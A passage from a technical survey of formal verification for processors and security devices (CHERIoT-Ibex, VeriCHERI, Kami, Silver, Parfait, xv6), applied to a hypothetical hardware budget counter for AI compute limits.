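Let *a*₀ be the initial state and *i*ₙ the inputs for step *n*: the instruction, any interrupt, and any data from memory. The translated model defines a function Spec for the next state and a function Out for the memory operation, if there is one:

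*a*ₙ₊₁ = Spec(*a*ₙ, *i*ₙ) and *o*ₙ = Out(*a*ₙ, *i*ₙ).

The circuit is observationally correct if, from the same initial state and with the same inputs, it performs exactly the memory operations *o*₀, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, in that order, forever. Addresses and written data must match, but the number of clock cycles between operations may vary.

The definition leaves out the core's internal registers because any statement about them depends on how the engineer interprets the circuit's signals. This omission doesn't matter for the budget counter, because the program permits work by writing to an interlock register, which on most systems has a memory address. A wrong number inside the core therefore does harm only when it changes something the core writes.

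CHERIoT-Ibex sometimes clears a capability's tag when the model would keep it. This is its only deviation from the model, and it is safe because it only takes rights away. But a proof about a program has to either allow for the extra clearing or show that the program never triggers it.

### The lemmas

The team added a "pipeline follower" to the design, logic that exists only for the proof. When an instruction leaves the execute stage, the follower passes the core's current state to Spec and stores the result. It then follows the instruction and compares every register update with the stored result. Jasper proves that they match, separately for each type of instruction. The team found most of the bugs at this step.

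These checks are not enough by themselves. Suppose a fault in the pipeline zeroes the register with the count between two instructions. Both instructions still pass, because Spec receives the same wrong number as the circuit. The team therefore proved "continuity", meaning that the state the follower passes to Spec always matches Spec's previous answer. If *s*ₙ is the circuit's state at the *n*-th query and abs translates a circuit state into an instruction-set state, then

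abs(*s*ₙ₊₁) = Spec(abs(*s*ₙ), *i*ₙ).

If the two machines start in matching states, so that abs(*s*₀) = *a*₀, then by induction abs(*s*ₙ) = *a*ₙ for every *n*. Another set of lemmas shows that the circuit's memory requests for each step agree with Out(abs(*s*ₙ), *i*ₙ), which equals *o*ₙ because abs(*s*ₙ) = *a*ₙ.

If the queries stopped, for example because the core got stuck after its tenth instruction, the core could do anything afterwards without violating the lemmas. Ploix and colleagues therefore proved liveness, which means that another query always follows within a fixed number of cycles. They bounded the time the core can spend on each part of the path from one query to the next and added up the bounds.

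Jasper proved the lemmas, but the final induction was originally done on paper. The team later used the proof assistant Lean to confirm that the lemmas imply the result, as Ploix reports in *Formal Verification for Processor Cores*.

### Proof by *k*-induction

All the lemmas hold for runs of any length, and Jasper proved most of them by *k*-induction. The tool first checks that a property holds in the first *k* cycles after a reset. It then checks that whenever the property has held for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one. This second check can start from any state, including states the circuit can never reach, so many true properties fail it.

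*COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) gives an example from CVA6-CHERI, a larger core whose instructions can wait in a queue with their results before taking effect. The property to prove is that each result is correct when it takes effect. The tool can start with a wrong result already in the queue, leave it there for *k* cycles, then let it take effect. However large *k* is, the property holds during the wait, because nothing takes effect, and fails in the next cycle. The solution is to prove the stronger property that every result in the queue is correct from the moment it appears, which rules out the impossible starting state.

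Engineers find most of these stronger properties by studying one false counterexample after another. On CHERIoT-Ibex, the most important one is that the precomputed bits beside each capability are always right. This was hard to prove for the whole core with Jasper, so the team split the core into blocks and proved that each block outputs only consistent capabilities if it receives only consistent ones. The combined proof took about two minutes. Other groups of lemmas took seconds or minutes, though the paper gives no total. The lead engineer, Louis-Emile Ploix, was an undergraduate at the time, so this kind of work does not always need a large team of specialists.

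### About 30 bugs

The verification found around 30 bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex, nearly all in the circuits Microsoft had added for capabilities. Many were minor, such as exceptions raised in the wrong order. The paper's introduction says four broke monotonicity, the rule that software can never increase a capability's rights, although the detailed account describes five. Melham reported that the team could exploit at least one from software to move a capability's bounds.

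One of the five involves details that the instruction set hides. For a small region, a CHERIoT capability stores only the lowest nine bits of each bound, and the processor takes the higher bits from the address. A capability for the 64-byte buffer at 4096 therefore stores the numbers 0 and 64. With the address at 4096 (8 × 512), they decode to the bounds 4096 and 4160. If the address changes to 4608 (9 × 512), the same numbers decode to 4608 and 4672. The processor must therefore check every change of address and clear the tag if the bounds would move.

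The bug was in an instruction that loads a capability from memory. If a certain bit of the instruction was set, the core correctly raised an exception but still sent the request to memory. A slow response could reach the writeback stage at the same time as another instruction's result. The circuit then merged the two addresses with a bitwise OR, and nothing checked the result. With 4096 from the loaded capability and 512 from the other instruction, the merged address is 4608, so the parser would have gained access to 64 bytes outside its buffer.

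Another bug resembles the faults in the budget counter. To check an access of *w* bytes, the circuit compared the access's address with *t* − *w*, where *t* is the capability's upper bound. For *t* = 0 and *w* = 4, the subtraction wrapped around to 2^32 − 4, so the check allowed accesses outside the bounds.

A third bug required three events within a few cycles: a program jumped outside its permitted code, the memory was slow to return the instruction there, and an interrupt arrived in the meantime. The core then saved the program's position as a capability without checking whether its bounds had moved. The designers had assumed that the fetch stage ruled out this case.

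The design was at an early stage, and Ploix and colleagues think ordinary testing would have caught some of the bugs, but they doubt it would have caught those that arise only when several instructions interact. The same method found a flaw in plain Ibex, which had already been tested extensively. After a certain instruction changed the memory protection settings, the core checked the next instruction against the old settings.

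Microsoft had fixed many of the CHERIoT-Ibex bugs by the time the paper appeared, and others were still under discussion. CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT* (2026) records that the core received the "CHERI Enabled" label on 26 March 2026. Ploix writes that the formal verification was cited as central to the decision to award the label.

### Exclusions and assumptions

The proof leaves out multiplication and division, which are hard for model checkers, and it applies only to a core built without the optional bit-manipulation instructions. It also omits the performance counters and some other special registers, mostly because the Sail model does not fully describe them. The team assumed that nobody switches the core into debug mode and that the memory bus never reports an error. They verified the fetch stage separately, showing that each instruction leaves its queue with the address it had on entry.

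Memory must accept each request within ten cycles and answer within another ten. If a program puts the core to sleep until the next interrupt, that interrupt must arrive within a bounded time. The whole induction depends on the two initial states matching, which the paper calls an "as of yet unproven assumption".

Every valid capability that arrives from memory must also be well formed. The team proved that the core never writes a malformed one, but a faulty device with DMA could put one in memory.

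### VeriCHERI

*VeriCHERI* (Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues, 2024), from RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau and Stanford, checks the same core without a model of its instructions. It starts from the security goal that a program must not read or change memory that its capabilities do not cover.

They let the model checker choose any address *x*. Let protected(*x*) mean that no capability within the running program's reach, in any register or buffer of the core, grants access to *x*. Three of their four properties are:

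- if protected(*x*) holds, the core does not write to *x* in this cycle;
- if protected(*x*) holds, the core does not read from *x* in this cycle;
- if protected(*x*) holds in one cycle, it holds in the next.

Because *x* is arbitrary, a proof covers every address, including the counter's. It also covers every program, up to the point where control passes to trusted code such as the operating system. The difficult part was finding every place in the circuit that can hold a capability. The proof of the third property failed nine times, each time because the list of these places was missing a register or buffer, and succeeded once the list reached 40 entries.

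The fourth property compares two copies of the core that differ only in protected memory. If the registers visible to a program ever differ between the copies, secret data has leaked. The comparison also covers leaks through timing, which observational correctness cannot detect because it does not account for how long operations take.

The group found three problems. One was that the setup guide reversed the on and off settings for the pin that enables CHERI protection, so a manufacturer who followed it could have built a chip without protection. Another was that the core stored an eight-byte capability as two four-byte writes but checked the bounds only for the first. If the parser's buffer had ended at 4156 and the counter had started there, storing a capability at 4152 would have overwritten half of the count.

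The third was a timing leak. If a program jumped to a protected address, the core fetched the data there before raising an exception, and two bits of that data affected how long the exception took. An attacker could learn two bits of each 32-bit word, or 16 bits of a 256-bit signing key. The fourth property holds with a fix that keeps such data out of the core.

This took about two person-months, and no property needed more than 31 minutes in OneSpin, a model checker from Siemens. But the four properties don't cover whether the core calculates correctly. A core whose unsigned comparison treated numbers as signed would pass all four and still let a malformed request reset the budget.

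### The limits of bounded checks

*riscv-formal* is an open-source framework that engineers can apply to many RISC-V cores with modest effort. They add an interface that reports each completed instruction's code, the registers it used, and any memory addresses and data. A script then generates a separate check for each instruction, and free tools search for a case in which the report differs from a model of that instruction. The models mainly cover the basic integer instructions and do not cover capabilities. *riscv-formal Flow*, from the documentation of the croyde-riscv core, notes that the checks also leave out privileged operations.

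The checks are normally bounded, typically to some tens of cycles after a reset. This is enough to find many ordinary pipeline bugs, but not to stop someone from deliberately hiding a fault. For example, a manufacturer could add a 16-bit register that counts comparisons and make the core invert the result of every 65,536th one. A 50-cycle search would find nothing wrong. On a guarantee processor, the count would reach 65,536 soon after start-up, and from then on the program would occasionally permit a request that it should refuse.

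*k*-induction finds this fault easily because the tool may start from any state. It starts with the hidden register one step before the end, and the next comparison gives the wrong result. The engineer can't rule out this counterexample by strengthening the property, because the core can reach that state.

### Guru: a proof-assistant approach

Guru is a hardware language inside the proof assistant Rocq. Murali Vijayaraghavan of Google, who also worked on Kami, a similar earlier language, is using Guru to build a CHERIoT processor whose proof would not depend on a model checker. Guru divides each clock cycle into a series of indivisible steps, so an engineer can reason about one step without knowing what else happens in the system.

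The plan also includes CHERIoT RTOS, the small operating system that runs on these cores. Its specification treats a call from one compartment to another as a single step that switches rights, restricts the stack and clears the part that the called code will use. If both proofs succeed, faulty or malicious programs cannot break the isolation between compartments.

*Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*, Vijayaraghavan's slides for a 2025 CHERI conference, lists the instruction-set specification as available, but the pipelined core and the operating-system proof as work in progress. The slides also describe known faults in how the existing operating system switches off interrupts to keep operations such as compartment calls indivisible. It sometimes switches them off unnecessarily and sometimes leaves them on when they must be off.

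### Running machine code on the verified circuit

A proof about a program normally uses the instruction set as its model of the processor. Rosemeyer's Oxford master's thesis, *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025), used the circuit itself in a proof about the part of CHERIoT RTOS that unseals capabilities. This code has 18 instructions on its main path and six branches to a short failure routine.

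Rosemeyer described each path as a sequence of events in the writeback stage, such as one instruction being there now and the next one following a cycle later. Jasper then had to prove that no register holds a capability that should have stayed secret at the end of any such sequence. An exception could also end the program at any of its 18 instructions, so there were 25 exit points to check.

One check failed for sealed objects shorter than 16 bytes. An instruction that read the object's type raised an exception while a register still held the unsealed capability, which covered a header that should stay hidden. SCI Semiconductor, which helps develop the operating system, confirmed the bug. The property holds if callers never pass an object that short.

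Proof time grew roughly in line with path length, starting at about seven minutes for 6 cycles, but the full 20-cycle path took about four hours, five times longer than expected from the trend. Rosemeyer assumed that no interrupts occur and that memory always responds in one cycle. Only a simplified eight-instruction fragment of the much more complex thread-switching code has a proof.

Testing and updating a 96-bit budget counter would take a few dozen instructions on this core, so the method might just be practical for that code. It would show that the code handles one request correctly. Proving the theorem about all requests would still require induction. The parser would probably be too long for this method.

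### Trust in model checkers

When Jasper or OneSpin reports that a property holds, the engineer has to trust the result. Unlike a proof assistant, these tools return only a verdict, with no proof to check, so a bug in them could hide a counterexample. Rosemeyer notes that Jasper's engines are proprietary and their exact implementation is not accessible. Two groups using different tools found overlapping faults in the same core, which is some reassurance, but not much for a government that distrusts the toolmaker's home country.

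lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex*, published in January 2026, describes how the organisation repeated its proof for plain Ibex with free software. Slang and Yosys turn the circuit and the translated Sail model into a simple logical format. A model checker called rIC3 then proves about 900 properties in under 45 minutes on a good machine. For each property, rIC3 can supply a certificate that a separate program can check, so nobody has to trust rIC3. The proof still depends on the Sail compiler, Slang and Yosys translating correctly.

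Any party to an agreement could therefore rerun the proof on its own computers and change the tools. CHERIoT-Ibex uses the same kinds of lemmas, so it may be possible to move its proof as well.

### The budget counter on CHERIoT-Ibex

A proof from the Sail model might show that the counter's machine code writes "permit" to the interlock only for requests within the limit. Observational correctness would extend that result to the circuit, because the circuit performs the same writes in the same order as the model. The designer would then no longer have to assume that the pipeline passes the right count to the subtraction.

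The proof does not cover multiplication or division, so the 96-bit version of the program is the better choice here. It needs only addition, subtraction and comparison, while the version that counts in units of a billion has to divide each request by a billion. The interlock also has to respond to the core within the time allowed for memory, and a slow bus might make it miss that limit.

A larger gap is that the proof does not cover the memory that holds the count. It treats data from memory as an input that could have any value, so it does not establish that a load returns what the program last stored. If a faulty memory controller always returned zero, the core would still be observationally correct, but the program would permit every request up to the full limit.

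seL4 cannot isolate the counter on this core, because it needs a memory management unit and CHERIoT-Ibex has none. The counter would depend on CHERI compartments and an operating system that still lacks a proof. CVA6-CHERI is large enough for seL4, but its verification is at an earlier stage. By March 2026, Ploix and van der Maas had found five bugs and proved the register results of the basic arithmetic, jump and capability instructions. They had yet to prove its control registers, program counter, exceptions and memory accesses.

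## Small devices proved from program to circuit

The proofs for seL4 and the verified compilers end at the instruction set, and the proof for CHERIoT-Ibex begins there. Two such proofs can be combined only if they define each instruction, memory and the start-up state in the same way. If any of these definitions differ, the system can have a bug that neither proof rules out. A few research groups have therefore built small devices for which a single theorem covers everything from the program to the circuit.

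The idea is old, but few people have carried it out. Lööw's *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL* (2021) counts essentially three earlier projects with this ambition: the CLI stack of the late 1980s, Verisoft from 2003 and DeepSpec from 2016.

### A lamp on a network

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, verified a controller that switches a lamp on and off when it receives commands over Ethernet. The task is trivial, but the device needs a network driver, a compiler and a pipelined RISC-V processor. They defined all of these in the Rocq proof assistant as one mathematical object and produced a machine-checked proof of its functional correctness.

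Programmers write the program in bedrock2, a simple C-like language, and prove it correct with bedrock2's own logic. A small verified compiler then translates it into RISC-V machine code, which runs without an operating system.

The theorem is about traces, which are sequences of reads from and writes to device registers. After the start-up sequence, an allowed trace consists of any number of rounds, each of one of these kinds:

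- The network card has no packet, and the controller does nothing.
- An invalid packet arrives, and the controller discards it.
- A valid packet arrives with a bit *b*, and the controller sets the lamp to *b*.

Every trace the circuit can produce with this program in its memory must be the beginning of an allowed trace. An attacker therefore cannot switch the lamp with an invalid packet, even one designed to overflow a buffer.

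A theorem of the same form for the budget counter could require every write of "permit" to follow a request for some *n* operations, and the sum of all permitted *n* never to exceed the limit. A controller that froze after start-up would satisfy both theorems.

The proof links the specification to the source code, the source code to the machine code, the machine code to the instruction set, and the instruction set to the circuit. Linking the machine code to the instruction set needed particular care because the project had two definitions of RISC-V, one convenient for reasoning about software and one for hardware. A separate proof shows that the two definitions match. Erbsen and colleagues point out that developers of neighbouring layers often work under subtly different assumptions, and a proof of this kind exposes such differences.

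The lamp controller checks the network card repeatedly instead of waiting for an interrupt. It has one core, no virtual memory and no devices with DMA. Its hardware is therefore much simpler than what seL4 requires.

### How Kami proves a pipeline correct

The lamp's processor comes from Kami, which is related to Guru but older. A Kami design consists of registers and rules. Each rule reads some registers and updates others in one indivisible step. The circuit may run several rules in the same clock cycle, but only if the result is the same as running them one after another.

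The specification is a machine that finishes each instruction before starting the next. The actual processor has four pipeline stages with queues between them. The processor refines the specification if the specification could also perform every sequence of memory and device operations that the processor can.

As in seL4's refinement proofs, the engineer defines a relation *R* between the states of the two machines. The engineer must then prove that, whenever the pipeline applies a rule from a state related by *R*, the simple machine can match it with the same outside operations and the resulting states are still related by *R*. The simple machine may take no step, as when the pipeline fetches an instruction, because fetching does not yet change anything the program can observe. It takes one full step when the pipeline applies the rule in which an instruction takes effect.

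While the budget counter's subtraction waits for the count to load from memory, the pipeline's register still holds an old number, but the simple machine has already finished the load. *R* can therefore require the two machines' registers to agree only where no result is outstanding, and the pipeline has to record which registers are waiting for a result. If the subtraction rule did not check this record, it would compute with the old number. No step of the simple machine would give the same result, so the engineer could not complete the proof for that rule.

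Branches need similar care. The pipeline predicts which instruction comes next and starts fetching it. *R* must therefore allow for wrongly fetched instructions, and the proof must show that the pipeline discards them before they have any effect.

Unlike the largely automatic proof for CHERIoT-Ibex, a Kami proof requires people to find *R* and guide the work, but the theorem can cover a family of designs. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, gives the example of a proof that holds for any number of cores. Engineers can also verify the processor and the memory system separately, because if processor P refines P′ and memory M refines M′, then P connected to M refines P′ connected to M′.

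The proof ends at the Kami description. Unproved tools translate this description into Bluespec, another hardware language, and then into Verilog, which further tools use to configure an FPGA. The trusted computing base includes all of these tools and Rocq.

Kami's refinement does not limit how long operations take. Its successor Kôika models clock cycles exactly, and MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* reports that this makes possible modular proofs that rule out timing leaks. The largest example MIT lists for Kôika is still small, a simple four-stage core for the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions.

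### A server that checks who is asking

Anyone who can send the lamp a valid packet can control it. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified a server that flips one bit of its state only when it receives a network message with valid public-key authentication. The specification describes the machine code, the network packets and the elliptic-curve mathematics behind the cryptography.

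The theorem establishes total correctness, meaning the program also finishes its work on each message. It includes a fixed bound on memory use, so unlike a CakeML program, the server cannot run out of memory halfway through a request.

Like the server, the update handler of a guarantee processor must check signatures before it changes anything. It would have to count *k* different valid signatures instead of checking one, and then install new firmware instead of flipping a bit. The server is good evidence that a proof can connect real cryptography, packet parsing and machine code.

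But the server's proof stops at the instruction set and does not include a circuit. It assumes a processor that executes the machine code correctly, so it covers more demanding software than the lamp's proof but less hardware. Erbsen and colleagues also report that productivity varied widely depending on which tool they used for which task.

### CakeML on the Silver processor

CakeML's compiler theorem extends down to machine code but assumes that the processor and its surroundings behave as modelled. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced much of this assumption with proofs. They designed Silver, a simple 32-bit processor with its own instruction set, and extended the compiler to generate code for it. All the proofs are in HOL4.

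One demonstration is a program that counts the words in a text. Its theorem has three main conditions: the input must fit in about five megabytes, the memory must initially contain the right program and data, and the memory chip and other external hardware must behave as the model requires. If they hold, then from some clock cycle onwards, the processor has halted and its output is the beginning of the correct answer. If it reports success, the output is the complete answer. The output may be incomplete because the program can run out of memory.

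Another refinement links Silver's circuit to its instruction set. For every number of instructions *k*, there is a number of clock cycles *m* such that the circuit after *m* cycles has the same registers and memory as the instruction-set model after *k* instructions. Lööw and colleagues call this link "quite weak" because it does not describe the circuit between those moments. To show that the output stays unchanged after the program ends, they had to prove separately that the processor does nothing in any later cycle.

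There is no operating system to handle input and output, so the team wrote the system calls in machine code and verified them by hand. This took much more work than they expected, but it exposed a serious mistake in CakeML's theorem. Some of its assumptions about how pointers align with memory words contradicted each other. No machine can satisfy contradictory assumptions, so the theorem as written guaranteed nothing, even though HOL4 had checked every step of its proof. The mistake was easy to correct, but nobody noticed it until someone tried to prove that a real design met the assumptions.

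A second problem appeared when the team first ran programs on Silver. The memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong, and CakeML's start-up checks failed. The theorem did not exclude this either, because it allowed a program to stop early for lack of memory and counted a failed check as the same case. The current start-up code falls back on a valid default setting instead.

Silver runs on an FPGA board and can run the CakeML compiler, but compiling a one-line program takes about four hours, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines takes a few seconds. Silver would be fast enough for the budget counter, which needs only a few dozen instructions per request.

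Silver's input handling is a bigger obstacle. An ordinary Arm processor on the same board loads all input into memory before the program starts, so no new requests can arrive while the program runs. The published theorems cover only programs that end, whereas a rule checker has to run indefinitely. Silver's "Interrupt" instruction sends a signal to other hardware and waits for a response, but devices cannot use it to interrupt the program. Silver also has no pipeline.

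Erbsen and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier projects for restricting interaction, inventing simplified instruction sets and using unrealistic input and output. All three criticisms apply to Silver.

### From Verilog towards gates

Silver's proof extends further down than the lamp's in one respect. Lööw and colleagues describe the circuit as a mathematical function in HOL4, and a tool translates the function into Verilog and proves, each time it runs, that the Verilog behaves like the function. Verisoft's processor was far more sophisticated than Silver, with a pipeline and out-of-order execution, but its developers relied on an unproved program for this translation.

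Lööw and colleagues apply the translation theorem to a small example circuit that counts pulses on a wire in an 8-bit register and sets a flag when the count exceeds ten. They first prove that the HOL4 function eventually sets the flag if pulses keep arriving. The theorem then gives the same result for the Verilog. The register wraps round to zero after 255, like the first version of the budget counter, but this is harmless because no later step clears the flag.

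The trusted computing base is still large. It includes HOL4, the formal meaning given to Verilog, the code that prints the Verilog as text, and Vivado, the commercial tool that turns the text into a configuration for the FPGA. The demonstration also relies on the memory chip, on unverified Verilog that connects Silver to the board, and on a Python script that loads the memory and handles output. Lööw and colleagues chose this set-up for convenience and believe others could shorten the list with little effort.

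Lööw later replaced part of Vivado's work with Lutsig, a verified tool that translates Verilog into a netlist, a list of an FPGA's basic logic elements and the connections between them. Properties proved about the Verilog therefore also hold for the netlist. Lutsig supports only some kinds of FPGA and accepts only a subset of Verilog, so it can process the HOL4 translator's output only if the circuit stays within that subset.

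Part of the difficulty is that Lutsig's proof has to deal with two meanings of Verilog, one for simulation and one for building circuits, which sometimes disagree. Suppose a circuit permits work if a register called `allowed` is 1, but the designer forgets to give the register a starting value. A simulator gives it the value X, for "unknown", and treats the condition as false, so the circuit appears to refuse. In the real chip, the register powers up as either 0 or 1, and if it is 1, the circuit permits the work. A proof based on the simulator's rules could miss this.

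After Lutsig produces the netlist, other software still has to place each element on the chip and route the wires. Lutsig targets only FPGAs, so it would not help with a custom chip, but it would suit the 2024 flexHEG report's suggestion to build the secure processor from three FPGAs that vote.

### Proving that a device leaks nothing else

The proofs for the lamp, the server and Silver show that a device gives correct outputs, but not that it keeps a key secret. A guarantee processor that signs claims must do both, like a hardware security module, which is a single-purpose device that stores keys and performs operations such as signing without releasing the keys.

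*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced a definition that covers both correctness and secrecy. The paper's framework, Knox, applies this definition to a whole device, including its circuit and firmware.

Suppose a device stores a secret eight-byte code, and its specification requires it to answer "yes" if a guess equals the code and "no" otherwise. Its firmware compares one byte at a time, takes four clock cycles for each, and stops at the first difference. The answers are always correct, but a guess with the right first byte takes four cycles longer, so an attacker who times the responses can find that byte in at most 256 attempts and then move on to the next. Finding the whole code takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, although there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible codes.

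Information-preserving refinement rules this out by comparing two worlds. The real world contains the device and a driver, a program that turns an honest user's commands, such as "check this guess", into signals on the device's wires. An attacker can use the driver or bypass it and set the wires directly in every clock cycle. The ideal world contains only the specification and an emulator, a program that has to imitate the signals on the device's wires. The emulator can send commands to the specification and receive answers but has no access to the secret.

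A device M refines a specification S, with respect to a driver *d*, if there is an emulator *e* for which nobody can distinguish the two worlds:

M with *d* ≈ S with *e*.

If the emulator can reproduce every signal on the wires from the specification's outputs alone, an observer of the wires cannot learn anything beyond those outputs.

No such emulator exists for the faulty code checker. If one device's code begins with 7 and another's begins with 9, both specifications return "no" for a wrong guess that begins with 7. The emulator receives the same information in both cases, so it must respond in the same clock cycle in both. The real devices respond at different times, so the proof fails.

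Suppose the firmware always compares all eight bytes and takes the same time for every guess. The emulator can then run a copy of the circuit with a dummy code, such as eight zeros, and replace the copy's answer with the specification's answer before it reaches the wires. The specification and the driver have to be trusted, but the emulator does not, because it exists only in the proof.

Knox's three case studies cover complete devices, including their timing. But Knox compares the specification with the circuit in one step. This is too hard for an SMT solver when the device uses public-key cryptography, because the solver must relate the abstract mathematics in the specification to heavily optimised arithmetic running on a pipelined processor.

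### Parfait

Parfait divides this step into smaller ones. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues proved in Rocq that information-preserving refinement is transitive, like ordinary refinement. They describe each device at five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, the same program in C, its assembly code, and the complete circuit with the firmware in its read-only memory.

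At the top level, the developer proves that the program does exactly what the specification requires for every command, including malformed ones. A malformed command must leave the state unchanged and always produce the same error message. One compiler then translates the program into C, and a second, CompCert, translates the C into assembly.

The last step compares the assembly code with the circuit. A tool runs both side by side, with symbols in place of unknown data. After an addition, for example, the assembly model and the circuit each hold a formula for the result, and an SMT solver proves that the two are equal. The tool then replaces both formulas with the same new symbol. Otherwise, later formulas would become too complicated over the tens of millions of clock cycles that a single signature takes.

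Timing enters the proof only at this last step, so the check catches a timing leak whether the programmer, the compiler or the processor caused it. If the circuit takes longer for some keys than for others, its timing no longer matches that of the emulator's copy, which runs on dummy data, and the check fails. The check also catches a stack overflow, because the circuit's stack has a limited size, while the stack in CompCert's model does not.

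Athalye and colleagues verified a device that signs certificates and one that hashes passwords, each on two RISC-V processors. One processor is Ibex and the other is the smaller PicoRV32. Sizes are in lines of code:

| Device | Specification | Software | Hardware | Time to check the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer on Ibex | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 80 hours |
| Signer on PicoRV32 | 40 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
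| Password hasher on Ibex | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 6 minutes |
| Password hasher on PicoRV32 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 minutes |

The proofs are short. The signer's software needed about 500 lines of proof and the Ibex hardware about 300, partly because the team reused an existing library of verified cryptography. Once the framework was ready, the team wrote and verified the password hasher in two hours and moved from Ibex to PicoRV32 in another two. These figures exclude the work on the framework itself and on the first device.

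The signer on Ibex produces 1.1 signatures per second at 100 megahertz, while two commercial security modules produce 12.5 and 13.7. Most of the difference comes from the CompCert compiler. The same device would produce 8.1 if compiled with GCC. One signature per second is probably enough for a guarantee processor that signs an occasional claim about a training run.

The lamp and Silver each have a single theorem in a single proof assistant, whereas Parfait combines results from several tools with an argument on paper. The compiler that produces the C code has only a partial proof, also on paper. CompCert defines assembly code in Rocq, so the team wrote a second definition for the hardware tool, and the two have to agree. The SMT solver and the tool that imports the circuit also need to be correct. GCC, which compiles the main loop and links the firmware, doesn't need to be correct, because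 the hardware check starts from the finished binary.

The team also removed Ibex's asynchronous resets, which the tool does not support, and replaced its multiplier with a simpler one. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to the Ibex core in OpenTitan chips.

The attacker in Parfait's model has taken over the computer the device is connected to and controls every digital signal. The model does not cover measurements of power use, temperature or radio emissions.

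### The budget counter as a security module

Of these projects, Parfait is the closest to what a guarantee processor would do. It covers a device that holds a key and a saved state, answers commands from a computer that may be hostile, and must not leak the key through timing. It also uses a modified version of a core that might well be used in a guarantee processor. The lamp and Silver have no secrets to protect, and the server's proof does not cover a circuit.

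The specification of the budget counter would be very short in Parfait's style:

```
state: used, which is 0 at first
on Request n:
    if n <= LIMIT - used:   add n to used and answer Permit
    otherwise:              leave used unchanged and answer Refuse
```

A proof would then cover the wires of the finished device. The count would still follow these rules even if an attacker sent a request of the wrong length or changed the signals mid-message. Parfait's model, unlike the one in the CHERIoT-Ibex proof, includes the device's memories, so the proof would show that the program reads back the count it last stored.

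The main loop already saves the new state before it sends the answer, as a usage limit requires. To keep a power failure from leaving the count half-written, the device stores two copies in non-volatile memory, with a flag showing which one is current. It writes the new count to the other copy and then switches the flag in a single write.

Parfait requires the time each command takes to depend only on the command, not on the stored state. An ordinary if-statement in the counter's code may break this rule, because permitting a request involves an extra addition. The resulting timing leak would be harmless because the count is not secret, but the proof would fail. The signer's error checks raise a similar problem, so the signer always computes a signature and then blanks it out if a check has failed. The counter could likewise always compute the new total and then select the old or the new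 one without branching.

The specification can still be wrong. The signer has an "Initialize" command that loads new keys and resets an internal counter to zero, and anyone connected to the device can use it. If a designer copied this command into the budget counter, the owner could reset the count at will and the device would still refine its specification. An authorised reset has to include a signature check, as in the 2024 server.

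A complete guarantee processor needs several features that Parfait's devices lack:

- Their firmware is in read-only memory, so nobody can update it.
- They run one program and handle one command at a time over a serial connection, without an operating system or DMA.
- Their processors are simple. Parfait would need new ideas to handle the out-of-order processors in larger security modules.

The hardware check also applies only to one firmware image on one circuit. It does not show that Ibex would run any other program correctly, so every new version needs another check. The check might take minutes for the budget counter, but it could take days for firmware with public-key signatures.

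If a device has a source of random numbers, its specification cannot fix a single answer to each command, so the definition of information-preserving refinement must be extended. Zhao (2024) presents an extended definition, called information-preserving refinement with randomness, in an MIT master's thesis.

One possible design would use a small core of this kind only to hold the counter and the signing key, while a larger processor handled the network and checked the accelerator's work. If an attacker took over the larger processor, the small core would be in exactly the situation that Parfait's proof covers. The interlock would have to accept permissions only from the small core, because otherwise the attacker could send them from the larger processor.

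### Interrupts, DMA and several cores

The larger processor would still need the features that the small devices leave out. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (October 2026) covers many of them, but only for software. It verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel from MIT, on a detailed model of an eight-core RISC-V computer. The model includes interrupts, virtual memory, cached address translations, a disk controller that uses DMA, and power failures at any moment.

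xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines in Rocq. AI agents wrote most of it under the direction of Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in 102 days. The proof is about the finished binary, so GCC does not have to be correct, and it includes the boot code and assembly routines that seL4's proofs take on trust.

Under the main theorem, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages to the console. For this to hold, the kernel must, among other things, schedule programs correctly across the cores, handle every interrupt and transfer data safely between disk and memory. The theorem also implies that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory.

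A theorem of this form could cover the budget counter from the rule checker down to the machine code of a whole system with drivers and several cores. The DMA part is particularly useful because no verified configuration of seL4 accounts for an IOMMU. But the proof assumes a disk controller that behaves as Kaashoek and Zeldovich modelled it, and does not cover a hostile accelerator that may try to write anywhere in memory.

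The proof does not guarantee that the system ever responds or that it keeps one program's data secret from another. seL4 has a proof of confidentiality, so it remains the better choice for protecting a signing key from a network driver.

This proof uses a model of the hardware. The processor model is the official Sail definition of RISC-V, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and corrected a bug. They wrote the models of the shared memory and devices themselves. Their theorem does not cover a circuit, so a processor with a pipeline error could still break every guarantee about xv6.

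## Security processors already used in AI and data-centre hardware

The lamp controller, Silver and Parfait's signer are research prototypes. AI and data-centre hardware already contains many small processors that start up, manage and protect other chips, and a designer could turn one of these into a guarantee processor. The main candidates are the control processors inside Nvidia's GPUs, whose design is secret, and two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra. All three are much closer to large-scale use than the prototypes, but have proofs that cover much less.

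### The processors inside Nvidia's GPUs

Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V. The GPU System Processor, which runs on some of these cores, communicates with the driver on the host computer and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. They consider processors on the accelerator's own die especially promising, because these have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with. New firmware might turn one into a guarantee processor on chips that customers already own. The manufacturer would have to help, since accelerators generally accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer.

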